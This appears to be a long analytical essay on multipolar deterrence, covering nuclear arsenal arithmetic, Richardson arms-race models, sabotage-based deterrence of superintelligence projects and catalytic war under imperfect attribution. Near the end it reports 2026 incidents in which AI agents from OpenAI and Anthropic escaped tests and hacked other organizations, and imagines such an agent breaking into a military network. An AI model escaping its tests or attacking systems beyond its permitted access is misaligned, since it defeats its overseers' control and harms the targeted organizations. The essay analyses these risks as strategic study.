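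Three armed countries cannot each have an arsenal as large as the other two combined. Suppose their arsenals are x, y and z. For the first two countries to meet this condition, x must be at least y + z and y must be at least x + z. Adding these inequalities and simplifying gives 0 ≥ 2z, so the third country must have no weapons.

But deterrence may not require parity. In 1964 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Krepinevich reasons that a country with two rivals needs 800 surviving weapons, because after using 400 against the attacker it would still have to deter the other. All three powers can have 800 surviving weapons at once. If the weapons are on submarines that nobody can find, the number of warheads the rivals own doesn't matter.

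For missiles in silos, the number of rivals makes a difference. Suppose three powers each have 3,200 single-warhead missiles, and each incoming warhead has an even chance of destroying its target, as Schelling assumes. Half of a country's missiles survive an attack by one rival, and a quarter, or 800, survive an attack by both. If each missile instead carries three warheads, the same 3,200 warheads sit in a third as many silos. Only 400 warheads then survive an attack by one rival, and only 50 survive an attack by both. A second rival is much more dangerous when one missile can destroy several others. China has developed a missile that can carry up to ten warheads.

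Krepinevich accepts that submarines may escape this problem, but points out that they eventually have to return to port. That is a reason to give the force at sea less weight, but not to ignore it, since the whole fleet needn't be in port at once.

### Striking first when a third power is watching

Robert Oppenheimer compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Adding a third power seems to make attacking even less attractive, because the attacker uses up weapons and leaves itself exposed to the third. Krepinevich doubts that this would help much in a crisis. A leader who expects an attack is choosing between attacking first and being attacked, and being attacked would also leave the country exposed to the third power.

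Both arguments can be right because a third power can affect two incentives differently. The incentive to strike depends on how attacking first compares with continued peace, while the incentive to preempt depends on how it compares with being attacked first. Suppose A, B and C have 1,000 weapons each. If A attacks B, A has 600 left, and if B attacks A, A has 300 left. An unprovoked attack would put A 400 weapons behind C, which gives A a new reason to keep the peace. But being attacked would put A 700 behind C, so once A is sure that an attack is coming, it has another reason to shoot first, because doing so would improve its position against C by 300 weapons.

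Military planners also have more possible wars to consider as the number of powers grows. If wars are counted separately by who attacks first, three powers can fight six one-on-one wars and six more in which two of them combine against the third. Nine powers can fight 72 one-on-one wars, and alliances add more.

Zagare's model of one defender and two challengers is less alarming. It has four types of defender and three types of each challenger, which makes 36 combinations. When everyone knows everyone's type, deterrence fails in ten of them (28 percent), compared with one in four (25 percent) in the equivalent game with a single challenger. In six of the ten failures, the first challenger would act even without the second. In the other four, it acts only because the second would join in. Zagare concludes that a defender should concentrate on deterring the first challenger.

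These counts of cases don't show how common each case is. If most real challengers are the cautious kind that wait for a partner, the second challenger matters a great deal. The model also assumes that the second challenger only reacts to the first. Zagare finds that when the players are unsure of one another's types, the second challenger matters most if the defender's threat is only moderately believable, which is likely around the time a rising challenger catches up. By that reasoning, the years when China's forces approach American ones in strength would be the most delicate.

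### Richardson's arms race with n nations

Even if nobody attacks, adding a rival may start an arms race. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson assumed that a nation builds arms in response to its rivals' arms, builds more if it has grievances, and cuts back as the burden grows. For n identical nations, the arms x of nation i change at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = k × (the sum of the other nations' arms) − a × xᵢ + g

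where k is the strength of the reaction to each rival, a is restraint and g is grievance. Let X be the total arms of all n nations. Each nation's arms provoke the n − 1 others, so adding up the equations gives

dX/dt = [(n − 1)k − a]X + ng

If a is greater than (n − 1)k, the total settles and each nation ends up with g/(a − (n − 1)k). Otherwise the total grows without limit. The table uses a = 1, k = 0.4 and g = 1.

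| Nations | (n − 1)k | Final arms of each nation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No limit |

Adding a third nation triples the arms of the first two, and adding a fourth sets off an arms race that never ends, even though no nation has become more hostile. Richardson noticed, in a passage MacKay quotes, that three nations can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. In this version of the model, this happens whenever k is between 0.5 and 1. Martins (2021) extended the model to several actors and found that no international system stays stable for an arbitrary number of them.

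That conclusion depends on nations reacting to every additional rival. If four nations form two alliances and react only to the other side, each has two rivals instead of three. With the same k, their arms settle at 5, as they do for three mutual enemies. If each nation reacts only to its strongest rival, the number of nations no longer affects the result. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, raises the more basic objection that nations in Richardson's models don't choose anything. In Fearon's own model, states do choose, and two equal ones can stop building once a sudden buildup would no longer give either of them enough of an advantage.

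Matthew Kroenig looked for arms racing among the United States, Russia and China in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) and found little. The United States was replacing missiles, submarines and bombers because they were wearing out. Russia began modernizing its forces before either of the others had started to build up, and the United States made no attempt to match Russia's much larger arsenal of short-range nuclear weapons. Kroenig gives four reasons why states often don't race: their strategy may not require parity, they may lack the money, their military organizations may get in the way, or they may be building for reasons unrelated to their rivals. But the United States did add a low-yield warhead to its submarine missiles in response to Russia, and Russia's more exotic weapons seem to be a response to American missile defenses.

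In Richardson's terms, Kroenig's evidence suggests that k is small and that arms buildups depend mostly on g. China's buildup is harder to explain this way. In 2022 the US Defense Department expected China to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030. Kroenig doubts that China was trying to protect its forces from an American first strike, partly because silos are easy to target. But in Schelling's arithmetic a large number of silos can protect a force even if each one is an easy target, so protection deserves more weight as a motive than Kroenig gives it. Kroenig also expected the United States to need a larger arsenal because of China's, which would be the kind of reaction k measures. He saw a real risk of a three-way race if Russia and China then responded, but preferred that risk to a failure of deterrence.

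### Waltz, Sagan and the three-body problem

Waltz thought deterrence could work among many nuclear powers. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that a small force is enough to deter if some of it can survive an attack, so new nuclear states don't need to match anyone else's arsenal. He also thought nuclear weapons make the consequences of a mistake so obvious that even ambitious leaders become careful. He wanted the weapons to spread slowly, and in 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable.

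The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that nuclear weapons are controlled by organizations with their own routines and interests, not by states acting as single, careful minds. Officers may favor attacking a rival before it is ready, neglect the dull work of making forces survivable, or hide accidents that embarrass them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Waltz could count this as a success for the system, though Sagan could reply that the success depended on one man.

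Waltz's argument is strongest for deliberate attacks, which leaders can decide against, and Sagan's is strongest for accidents. Each new nuclear state adds another organization that can fail, usually one with a small force and little experience. Zagare criticizes the kind of theory Waltz relied on for assuming that states are rational when threatened but irrational enough to carry out a suicidal retaliation. These assumptions are inconsistent, so theorists can use them to argue either for or against spreading the bomb.

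Most recent writers on the United States, Russia and China are pessimistic. Litwak, in *Tripolar Instability*, expects the balance to become less stable as arms control breaks down and the great powers extend their competition into cyberspace and outer space. But Litwak thinks governments can manage the risks even if they can't remove them. Lee (2026), in *The Three-Body Trap*, compares the three powers to three objects in orbit, whose motion no general formula can predict. China and Russia are increasingly aligned but operate separately, so the United States can't treat them as one opponent or as two unrelated ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race to build advanced AI would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

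Krepinevich uses the same comparison with astronomy, but a system can be impossible to solve exactly and still be safe. The solar system has far more than three bodies, and its planets have kept their orbits for billions of years. Krepinevich's more practical worry is that a third large arsenal will lead to a fourth and fifth, as India responds to China, Pakistan to India, and Japan or South Korea to doubts about American protection. He suggests that the three largest powers might discourage newcomers by keeping much bigger arsenals, perhaps 6,000 warheads each. That might limit the number of great nuclear powers, but it would make war far more destructive if deterrence failed.

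AI could affect all of these relationships by making weapons easier to find or by speeding up the response to a warning. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that AI's effect depends heavily on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to trust an unproven algorithm with early warning, while one that fears losing its forces in the first few minutes has more reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to do so than the United States.

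This means the number of nuclear states affects the risk in a second way. New nuclear states tend to have small, vulnerable forces, so they may be the most willing to hand decisions to machines. A state that feels safe from one rival may also not feel safe from two. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. In computer monitoring experiments he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when other information showed it was wrong.

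Horowitz is skeptical that AI will soon expose every hidden weapon. An attacker would have to track all of a country's mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones that hunt submarines have limited power and communicate poorly. Uncrewed craft that stay out for months might even make a small country's retaliation more reliable, if its leaders could keep control of them.

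### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that holds its fire has a better chance of avoiding disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that restraint doesn't offer this benefit in a race to build AI as capable as people. Suppose a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π, winning is worth V, and retaliation does damage D. Ignoring any losses from the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (1 − π)D/π. If D = 100, V must be greater than 100 when π = 0.5 and greater than 900 when π = 0.1.

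Extra rivals can make such a strike less attractive. If an attacker has to disarm two rivals, with an independent 50 percent chance of success against each, π falls to 0.25 and the prize must be worth more than 300. But this assumes that both rivals would retaliate. In the paper's AI race, as in the one Dziuda described, waiting does not protect an actor from a catastrophe caused by a competitor, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to go ahead.

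Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to restore deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. The threat of sabotage should make states less willing to try. MAIM is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and improve themselves very quickly.

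The threat works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur acts before an attack, so the scheme doesn't need a second-strike capability, and the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had criticized the scheme for lacking the reliable retaliation and attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think this applies the wrong standard.

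*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a harder objection. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. If a project is worth 100 and sabotage would stop it 80 percent of the time, continuing is worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters only if continuing brings other losses greater than 20. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would bring such losses. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would show rivals that stronger measures were justified.

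### More watchers, more mistakes

Under MAIM, any rival that sees a project as an imminent threat may disrupt it. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most alarmed state decides for everyone. The table assumes that every power has one project and watches all the others, and that watchers make errors independently. For illustration, each watcher has a 5 percent chance a year of attacking a given harmless project by mistake and a 30 percent chance of missing a real bid for dominance.

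| Powers | Watcher–project pairs | At least one mistaken attack in a year | A real bid that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 6 | 26% | 9% |
| 4 | 12 | 46% | 3% |
| 9 | 72 | 98% | Under 0.01% |

Additional powers make it much harder for any one of them to win in secret, but they also make it much more likely that a conflict will start without good cause. The last column is probably too optimistic, since a project hidden well enough to fool one intelligence service may also fool the others.

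Noticing a bid is useful only if somebody acts on it. Sabotage is risky for the saboteur, but every other rival benefits without taking that risk. Suppose the expected harm to the saboteur is a fifth of what each rival would lose if the bid succeeded. A single rival would always act. If there are several rivals who can't coordinate, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when there is a one-fifth chance that nobody else acts. The chance that nobody acts at all is then 4 percent with two rivals, 9 percent with three, and 16 percent with eight.

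Free riding and false alarms partly offset each other, because states that leave enforcement to others also make fewer mistaken attacks. If states can sabotage anonymously, they risk less by acting, so fewer hold back, but they also risk less by attacking hastily.

Hendrycks and Khoja remark that a third country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a country has little AI of its own for others to sabotage, so deterrence by sabotage is hardly mutual. The rest of its relationship with the leading powers, including their nuclear weapons, restrains it instead.

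### Private projects and red lines

Governments also have to know which signs of a rival's progress to watch. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model built for much less than its American competitors spent. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China were stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

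Arnold counted at least a dozen American companies working on leading AI models, with more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. Many of these companies work at several sites, which strains the intelligence services that have to watch them. Spying can also make things worse, because information about a rival's progress may help the spy's own country reach the same goal first.

Private projects also make deterrence harder. A threat against a government affects a company only if the government knows what the company is doing and can stop it. Otherwise, a rival may punish the government for a decision the company made. Projects in countries with allies are even harder to deter, because bombing a French data center to stop a French company could draw all of France's allies into the conflict.

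Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They want states to discuss their red lines, inspect one another's data centers and start with milder sabotage, so that mistakes do less damage. Their answer is reasonable if the inspections exist. Without them, a false alarm seems more dangerous among states that have prepared to act on it quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that both MAIM and an open race could lead to nuclear escalation, but leaves open which is more likely to do so.

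Hendrycks and Khoja think red lines needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems keen to test the limit. But a developer with eight rivals has to guess eight vague limits instead of one, and stay below the lowest. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the threat works only if the important parties already believe in it, and that someone always misses the message. If each government independently had a 90 percent chance of understanding the rules, the chance that all of them understood would be 81 percent with two governments and 39 percent with nine.

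The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. A short warning would be worst for a large group, since nine governments would need much longer than two to agree on what they are seeing.

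Two proposals from RAND rely less on the threat of attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry better able to withstand attacks, much as survivable forces steadied the nuclear rivalry. Resilience works better when there are many rivals, because a country that can absorb an attack doesn't have to judge every rival's intentions correctly. But it works against MAIM, which relies on projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since protecting a data center from mistaken attacks also protects it from justified ones.

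## Can one actor set off a war between others?

If a state secretly sabotages a rival's data center, the rival may retaliate against someone else. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two parties that a third party set off, on purpose or not. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst drives a reaction but is left unchanged.

In 1962, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn listed catalytic war, which a third party deliberately sets off between others, as one of four kinds of war. According to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), the others are inadvertent war, which starts with an accident; war by miscalculation, which starts with a misreading; and calculated war, in which a government chooses to strike first. Kahn also expected that once small states had nuclear weapons, "arranged accidents" would become more likely, as would real ones. Kobe's journal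 article *A theory of catalytic war* also appeared in 1962. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, by the political scientist James Johnson, says the main Cold War fear about catalytic war was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The victim may not be able to tell a deliberate provocation from an accident, but the two need different remedies. A deliberate instigator has to hide its role, so the fear of discovery may deter it. Deterrence can't prevent an accident, but whoever causes one usually has good reason to admit it quickly.

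Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, insisted that wars are caused by somebody's decision to fight, not by accidents or a third party's mischief. He thought novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how such a war might begin. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia, apparently by mistake.

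### Counting the openings

Any of n actors can be the instigator, and the remaining n − 1 actors form (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs. This gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 combinations of an instigator and a pair, which is zero for two actors, 3 for three and 252 for nine. Adding a tenth actor creates 108 more combinations but only nine more pairs of actors.

The instigator doesn't have to be a capable actor, because it relies on other actors' weapons. Any of the 184 members of the United Nations without nuclear weapons could in principle try to start a war within one of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states, which adds 6,624 combinations of instigator and pair. That count leaves out terrorist groups, companies and individuals.

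As with dyads, most of these combinations are harmless. To estimate the risk from them, we also need to know how often an actor would attack and whom the victim would blame.

### A model of blame

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled a defender that can't be sure who attacked it. Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the model applies to any attack with several suspects.

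One defender faces n potential attackers. With probability γ, one of them, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal s, which might include the location of a server or the style of malicious code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual seems to have happened. Signal s has probability πᵢˢ if attacker i attacked and π₀ˢ if nobody did. The defender can therefore miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker.

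Attacker i gains xᵢ from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K from an attack, and K is so large that even retaliating against the guilty attacker never makes up for the loss. Retaliating against attacker i is worth yᵢ to the defender if i is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent. Each attacker knows its own x and the defender knows its own y, but the others know only how likely each value is.

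If pⱼ is the chance that attacker j uses an opportunity, the defender's belief that attacker i is guilty after signal s follows from Bayes' rule:

βᵢˢ = γpᵢπᵢˢ / [nπ₀ˢ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼˢ − π₀ˢ)]

The numerator is proportional to the chance that i attacked and produced this signal, and the denominator to the chance of seeing the signal at all. The defender retaliates against i if yᵢ exceeds 1 − βᵢˢ, the chance that i is innocent. Attacker i attacks if xᵢ exceeds Σₛ(πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ)rᵢˢ, where rᵢˢ is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after signal s. This sum is the amount by which attacking raises i's chance of suffering retaliation. Only the increase matters, because i may be blamed for a false alarm even if it doesn't attack.

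The formulas become simple if the defender detects every attack and has no false alarms, but has no information about who attacked. Suppose every x and y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each of the n suspects is then guilty with probability 1/n, so the defender retaliates against each with probability 1/n. An attacker strikes if its gain is above 1/n, which happens with probability 1 − 1/n. Attackers use 50 percent of their opportunities when there are two of them, 67 percent when there are three, and 90 percent when there are ten. If the defender could trace every attack perfectly, retaliation would be certain and would outweigh any attacker's gain, so nobody would attack.

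This calculation holds the number of opportunities fixed, so the increase comes entirely from weaker deterrence. If each attacker instead has one opportunity of its own each year, the expected number of attacks per year is n × (1 − 1/n), or n − 1. Two attackers would then produce one attack a year on average, and ten would produce nine.

If each of n suspects faces a 1/n chance of retaliation, the defender still hits one suspect per attack on average, however many suspects there are. But the share of this retaliation that falls on innocent parties is 1 − 1/n, or nine-tenths with ten suspects. The defender could avoid a war with the wrong country by retaliating only when it was more than half sure who had attacked. With two or more equally likely suspects, however, it would then never retaliate, so attackers would not be deterred and would use every opportunity they got.

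The example also suggests that counting openings overstates the danger. If every actor is both a possible attacker and a possible victim, with one opportunity a year, three actors produce 0.75 misdirected retaliations a year and nine produce 6.9. That is about a ninefold increase, compared with an 84-fold increase in openings. A single attack can't set off every pair at once, and the more suspects there are, the less likely the victim is to pick any particular one.

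### Hiding behind the boldest attacker

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose there are two attackers, the defender still can't trace attacks, and the first attacker now wants something badly enough to attack at every opportunity. After an attack, the defender's belief that the second attacker did it falls from 50 percent to 38 percent. The defender is then less likely to retaliate against the second attacker, so the second attacker uses 62 percent of its opportunities instead of 50 percent. With ten attackers, the effect almost disappears, because the other nine were already using 90 percent of theirs.

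Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity if the first American instinct after every cyberattack is to retaliate against Russia and China. A country therefore can't deal with its rivals one at a time, starting with the most threatening.

This escalation doesn't continue forever. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others, so if all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium. In it, a naturally aggressive attacker also becomes more selective about when to attack, because it faces more retaliation than the rest.

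### Why better attribution can backfire

In one of the paper's examples, a defender suffers more attacks when its information improves. Iran faces two potential attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who is guilty. Before the improvement, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it notices all look Israeli, but a third of all Saudi attacks look Israeli and only a third look Saudi. Israel uses 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 percent, and Iran retaliates against whichever country seems responsible.

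Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran is now too unsure who is behind apparent Saudi attacks to retaliate for them, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that Israel is behind an apparent Israeli attack falls from 76 percent to 67 percent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

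A second example has only one suspect. The United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. An apparent attack without the snippet now seems more likely to be a false alarm, so the United States retaliates against it less often. With the paper's numbers, the share of opportunities to attack that North Korea takes rises from 25 to 33 percent.

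These are constructed examples, and they depend on the attackers knowing what the defender can detect. By contrast, having fewer false alarms always reduces attacks, and so does catching more of the attacks whose source is clear. It can even be better to miss an attack entirely than to detect it and suspect the wrong party, because the mistaken suspicion makes the evidence about everyone else less clear.

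A defender can also deter attacks by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. In another of the paper's examples, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the signal is strong or weak, and is attacked at every opportunity. If it can commit, it retaliates 75 percent of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one, and attacks fall to one opportunity in four. This is an argument against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's 2010 proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory, since the location of a server is usually a weak signal. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, add that a defender may gain by sending vague signals about its ability to retaliate. Some of these signals deter the attacker, while others lure the attacker into attacking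 more, which also benefits the defender.

### Teenagers, the Olympics and borrowed tools

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over weapons inspections, the Defense Department found that someone was breaking into military computer networks and taking sensitive data. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators in the case, known as Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Under the rule Clarke and Knake proposed, the United Arab Emirates would have had to answer for the attacks.

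Nobody in that case seems to have wanted a war or tried to frame Iraq. A false flag is an attack disguised as another actor's work. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, a cyberattack disrupted television and internet systems. American officials concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had carried it out through North Korean internet addresses. The US National Security Agency has also reported that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East.

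The choice of North Korea and Iran fits the model well. Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the others and found that it prefers those that attack often and are easy to detect, identify and copy. Easy identification helps the imitator because, if clues pointing to North Korea are usually right, the victim will tend to believe them even when the imitator planted them. North Korea already had a reputation for cyberattacks after its hack of Sony Pictures.

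China's reputation may instead have protected it from retaliation. Investigators traced two large spying operations, Titan Rain and GhostNet, to computers in China. The GhostNet investigators warned in 2009 that another state could have been operating from there to mislead observers. The United States appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate in either case. If everybody knows that others would be tempted to frame a country, that country can carry out an attack itself and claim it was framed.

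Russia's aim at the Olympics was apparently to avoid blame, and starting a war between the two Koreas would have been a far more ambitious project. These cases are good evidence that states disguise their attacks, but weak evidence that they use the disguise to make others fight. (How often cyberattacks of any kind lead to military conflict is a separate matter.)

### AI as a catalyst

*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that technology has made such a war more plausible, though many had considered the idea unworkable. A group that wants a nuclear explosion no longer has to steal or build a bomb if it can trick someone who already has one into using it. The Arms Control Association's review of Johnson's later book describes the same risk from states without nuclear weapons.

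Johnson's article for the Modern War Institute gives three fictional scenarios. In the first, a group attacks the computers of two rival states so that each blames the other. In the second, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of one state's missile launchers moving, and its rival strikes first. In the third, a state leaks a fake video of a rival's generals planning an attack, and the supposed target's intelligence systems classify it as real.

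In a two-sided attack, the instigator needs to fool only one side. If each state independently has a 10 percent chance of believing the deception and attacking, targeting both raises the chance of war from 10 to 19 percent. But it also leaves evidence with both victims. If the two governments talk, each will learn that the other has suffered a similar attack, which would be hard to explain if the other were the attacker.

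A much cruder fake, which needed no AI, has already provoked a nuclear threat. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister didn't check the story and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry then said the story was fictitious. Better fakes will presumably fool more careful people, though Johnson notes that other AI systems might expose them and that a government can privately tell its rival that a report is false.

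AI agents could also start a conflict that nobody planned. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, became public before its source did. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company* reported OpenAI's confirmation about a week after the attack. Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified itself as the source in a blog post. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported a similar disclosure by Anthropic at the end of the month.

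In these cases the developers admitted their agents were responsible. Suppose the agents had instead broken into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might have correctly traced the attack to an American company's computers but wrongly concluded that the American government had ordered it. They would have needed to establish who decided to attack as well as whose machine the attack came from, and with an escaped agent, it may be that no person made that decision. The American government could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but China would expect the same denial from a guilty government.

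Deliberate attackers may also become harder to tell apart. Investigators look at the language and style of malicious code, but an AI model can write in whatever style its user asks for. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, identifying the model does little to identify the user. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, different attackers would produce nearly the same signals, so suspicion would fall more evenly on everyone. AI could also help investigators, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

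### Has it ever happened?

No third party has ever set off a nuclear war, as the Modern War Institute article acknowledges. There also seems to be no clear case of a false flag starting a major conventional war between two other states.

Kahn's own example, the First World War, is catalytic only in the broad sense that a small group's act led much larger powers to fight. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 set off the crisis, but the police caught the assassin on the spot, so nobody had to guess who fired. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* points out that all the major combatants had drawn up plans for the war long before. They were ready to fight, and a different incident might also have started the war.

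In the best-known false flags, a country staged a pretext for a war it wanted to fight itself. On the night before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, for example, SS men posing as Poles attacked a German radio station at Gleiwitz. The Six-Day War comes closer to a case of one country setting off a war between others. In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, and within a month it was at war with Israel. This was a false report and not a false flag, Egypt and Israel were already enemies, and historians disagree about whether the Soviets knew the report was wrong. Still, it suggests that information from a third party can help start a war even when no attack has taken place.

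The absence of any known catalytic nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. There have been at least two nuclear states for 77 years. If the chance of such a war had been 3.8 percent a year, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of avoiding one for that whole period. A false flag that worked perfectly would also be recorded as an ordinary attack by the country it framed, though such secrets get harder to keep as archives open.

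### Does doubt make governments careful?

In the model, a less certain defender retaliates less. Whether a real government can safely wait for certainty depends on whether its forces would survive an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability b that a particular rival is attacking it. Striking the rival by mistake would cause harm W, and waiting if the attack is real would cause extra harm D. Striking looks better only if b is above W/(W + D). Suppose W is 100. If the government's forces would survive, D might be 10, and it would need to be 91 percent sure before striking. If its forces would be destroyed on the ground, D might be 300, and 25 percent would be enough.

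The survivable forces that Schelling favored also give a country time to check on accidents and mischief. He distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air at all times might cause more accidents, but it could make war less likely because the country wouldn't have to react at once.

More suspects can also encourage caution. If a victim suspected eight other nuclear states equally, each would have a 12.5 percent chance of being guilty, which is below either threshold. But suspicion is rarely spread so evenly. If India or Pakistan were attacked during a crisis between them, it would mainly suspect the other. Having more suspects therefore protects least where a catalyst would be most effective, between two hostile powers with vulnerable forces and little time. Baum and colleagues include this path in their model of nuclear war, in which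 a terrorist's bomb or an accidental explosion convinces a state that a nuclear rival has attacked it.

Kahn was more hopeful in 1965. He expected nuclear states with reliable command and control to be extraordinarily cautious after a nuclear exchange between others, and careful not to respond blindly even to an attack on themselves. That seems plausible for a government with time to think, but much less so for one with a few minutes of warning.

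Baliga and colleagues suggest that confusion about who attacked could even stop a conflict from spreading. If A secretly retaliates against C by mistake, C may not know whom to hit back, so the retaliation stops. They call this a possible "firewall". It could work for cyberattacks, but not for missiles, whose source is usually obvious. In 2018 the United States left open a nuclear response to a devastating nonnuclear attack, including a cyberattack. If such a response hit an innocent nuclear power, that country would know who had done it. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always reduces attacks, but the model leaves out how an innocent victim would respond.

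Schelling wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to be able to reassure each other quickly after an accident or a third party's mischief, even before they knew what had happened. At first, each would only need to show that it wasn't treating the event as an attack. Standing down would be harder if both had put their forces on alert. Whichever side did so first would be exposed, so they would have to do it together, probably with inspections that neither would accept in normal times. Schelling was thinking of two powers. With nine, some of which may be on alert only because the others are, many more governments would have to agree on how to stand down.

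## Does agreement get harder as the number of parties grows?

To stand down together or settle any other dispute, governments need terms that they all prefer to fighting. For two rational governments, such terms nearly always exist, because even the winner of a war loses lives and money. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

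If A would win a war with probability p, and the war would inflict losses of a on A and b on its opponent (as shares of the prize), both sides would rather accept any settlement that gives A between p − a and p + b than fight. This bargaining range is a + b wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is private information. If both sides are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other.

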